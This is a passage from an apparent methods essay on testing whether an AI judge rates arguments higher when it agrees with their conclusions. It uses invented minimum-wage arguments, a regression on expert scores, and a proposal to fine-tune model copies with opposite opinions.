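Agreement affects this judge's ratings more than quality does, and the judge rates flawed arguments it agrees with above good ones it disagrees with. It also separates good from flawed arguments less well when it agrees with them (a difference of 0.20) than when it disagrees (0.30). A general response bias does not affect either score, because adding 0.05 to every rating would leave both unchanged.

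This judge could pass every check described so far. Its ratings could stay the same when someone rewords, translates or reorders the arguments, or adds the user's opinion. For the reasons given earlier, it could also do well on LMCA's ranking test, or match the scores of an expert who shares its opinions and bias.

As with the content effect, a low agreement bias means little by itself, since a judge that gave every argument 0.6 would score zero.

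### A test that varies agreement and quality separately

To fill in these four cells, a researcher needs opposing arguments with the same flaw. The minimum wage is a suitable topic because many judges will have an opinion about it. These examples use invented figures.

| | Conclusion: the rise cost jobs | Conclusion: the rise created jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Good argument** | After a state raised its minimum wage, employment fell by 2%. In similar neighbouring states that left theirs alone, it did not change. So the rise cost jobs. | After a state raised its minimum wage, employment grew by 2%. In similar neighbouring states that left theirs alone, it did not change. So the rise created jobs. |
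| **Flawed argument** | After a state raised its minimum wage, employment fell by 2%. So the rise cost jobs. | After a state raised its minimum wage, employment grew by 2%. So the rise created jobs. |

The flawed arguments leave out what would have happened without the rise. The good ones are much better because they include a comparison with neighbouring states, though they are not conclusive.

**Before showing the judge any argument, the researcher records its belief** by asking how likely it is that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses the same order to study sycophancy, recording a model's answer before adding a hint about what the user thinks. The researcher should ask the belief question in a separate session, so that the judge's answer cannot influence its later ratings, and in several wordings. If the answers change with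 the wording, the judge has no stable belief on that topic to test.

A test of how a judge's opinions affect its reasoning will show little if the judge can't recognise a flaw, such as a missing comparison, even on a subject it has no opinion about. Arguments about an invented fertiliser and crop yields would show whether it can. In one of the studies that Pate and colleagues repeated with language models, the models' ratings did not reliably follow the original researchers' classification of arguments as strong or weak.

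**One test hides the conclusion from the judge.** In one session, the judge sees the evidence and both possible conclusions, but not which one the writer drew. It says which conclusion the evidence supports and how strongly. In another session, it rates the full argument. If its rating rises only when it sees a conclusion it favors, the conclusion is affecting the rating. Matching ratings don't rule out this effect, because the judge may have guessed the writer's conclusion from the evidence. Some arguments also have nothing left to rate without their conclusion, such as the LMCA objections that merely express disagreement with a controversial view.

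As proposed earlier, the judge reports separately on the support, the evidence and the conclusion. Only the rating of support should be independent of the judge's opinion. An economist may reasonably doubt a claim that employment grew, but should record that doubt in the report on the evidence.

**Compare ratings with expert scores.** Planted flaws won't all be equally serious, so experts should rate the arguments too, and the experts should include people on both sides of the question. The researcher can then fit this equation to the judge's ratings of support:

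rating = a + b × quality + c × agreement + d × quality × agreement

Quality is the experts' score and agreement comes from the belief that the judge reported at the start. For the judge in the example, with quality and agreement each coded as 0 or 1, the equation is

rating = 0.30 + 0.30 × quality + 0.35 × agreement − 0.10 × quality × agreement

The 0.35 is the effect of agreement on flawed arguments. For good arguments the effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the average of the two is the agreement bias of 0.30. With real data, quality and agreement can take any value between 0 and 1, so the equation uses more information than the four averages. But if all the experts share the judge's opinion, their scores may contain some of the same bias, which would make c too small.

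If a developer trains a judge on expert ratings and wants to know whether it has become less biased, the training data must exclude the test topics. For a test on the minimum wage, it must also exclude closely related topics such as trade unions, because people's opinions on these topics tend to be correlated.

The researcher also needs to know how much a judge's ratings vary when the request stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and found that rewording a request reduced agreement on all four of its tasks. It recommends comparing any such change with how often a judge disagrees with itself on an identical request. Each judge in the test proposed here should therefore rate some arguments twice with the same request.

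The test would need a fairly large number of arguments. If ratings within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 arguments per cell give a margin of error of about ±0.04 for the agreement bias. That assumes the ratings are independent, which they won't be if many arguments concern the same topic. Fifty topics with a few arguments each would be much more informative than two topics with a hundred each.

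### When reversing the conclusion changes the argument

The main objection to this design is that changing an argument's conclusion can also change how good the argument is. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise a common experiment in which people rate identical methods that lead to politically welcome or unwelcome results. Researchers often treat a difference in ratings as proof that people reason towards the conclusion they want. But people who want different conclusions usually also hold different factual beliefs, which can affect how they should judge the same methods.

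The minimum wage arguments have a related problem. If the judge knows that employment normally grows by 2% a year, growth of 2% after the wage rise is no evidence that the rise created jobs, because employment would have grown anyway. A fall of 2% is four points below the normal trend, which is some evidence that the rise eliminated jobs. The missing comparison is therefore a more serious flaw in the argument that the rise created jobs, and a judge with no opinion about the minimum wage should rate the two arguments differently.

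The researcher could add that employment had been flat for years. This would make the two arguments equally strong again, but it would also reduce the flaw, since a flat trend is a kind of comparison. Using the expert scores is better, because the researcher no longer has to assume that both flawed arguments are equally bad. If the experts rate one higher, the equation accounts for the difference.

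It also helps to compare judges with opposite opinions on the same text. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019), a meta-analysis of political bias, included only studies in which both liberals and conservatives made the judgements. If each group rates the argument for its own side higher, the explanation can't simply be that one argument is better. Using the same text answers the objection that the argument has changed, but not the one about background knowledge, since the two groups may know different facts.

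Language models allow a stricter comparison than people do. A researcher could invent a subject, such as the effect of a fictional country's fishing ban, and fine-tune two copies of one model to hold opposite, randomly assigned opinions about it. Neither copy would have any real knowledge of the subject. The researcher would have to check that each copy had adopted its opinion, since giving a model a persona does not reliably make it judge as a person with the persona's beliefs would. The training text should also state the opinions without arguing for them, because example arguments could teach the copies different standards for judging arguments.

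Even then, a difference between the copies' ratings would not always be a mistake. As with the telepathy reports, a copy may reasonably suspect a hidden problem in a study whose result it doubts, but that does not excuse overlooking a missing comparison that it noticed in the opposing argument. It would therefore help to ask each copy to list the flaws it finds as well as give ratings. If both copies notice the missing comparison in arguments they disagree with but miss it in arguments they agree with, the researcher has found belief bias, even if the two conclusions were never equally plausible.
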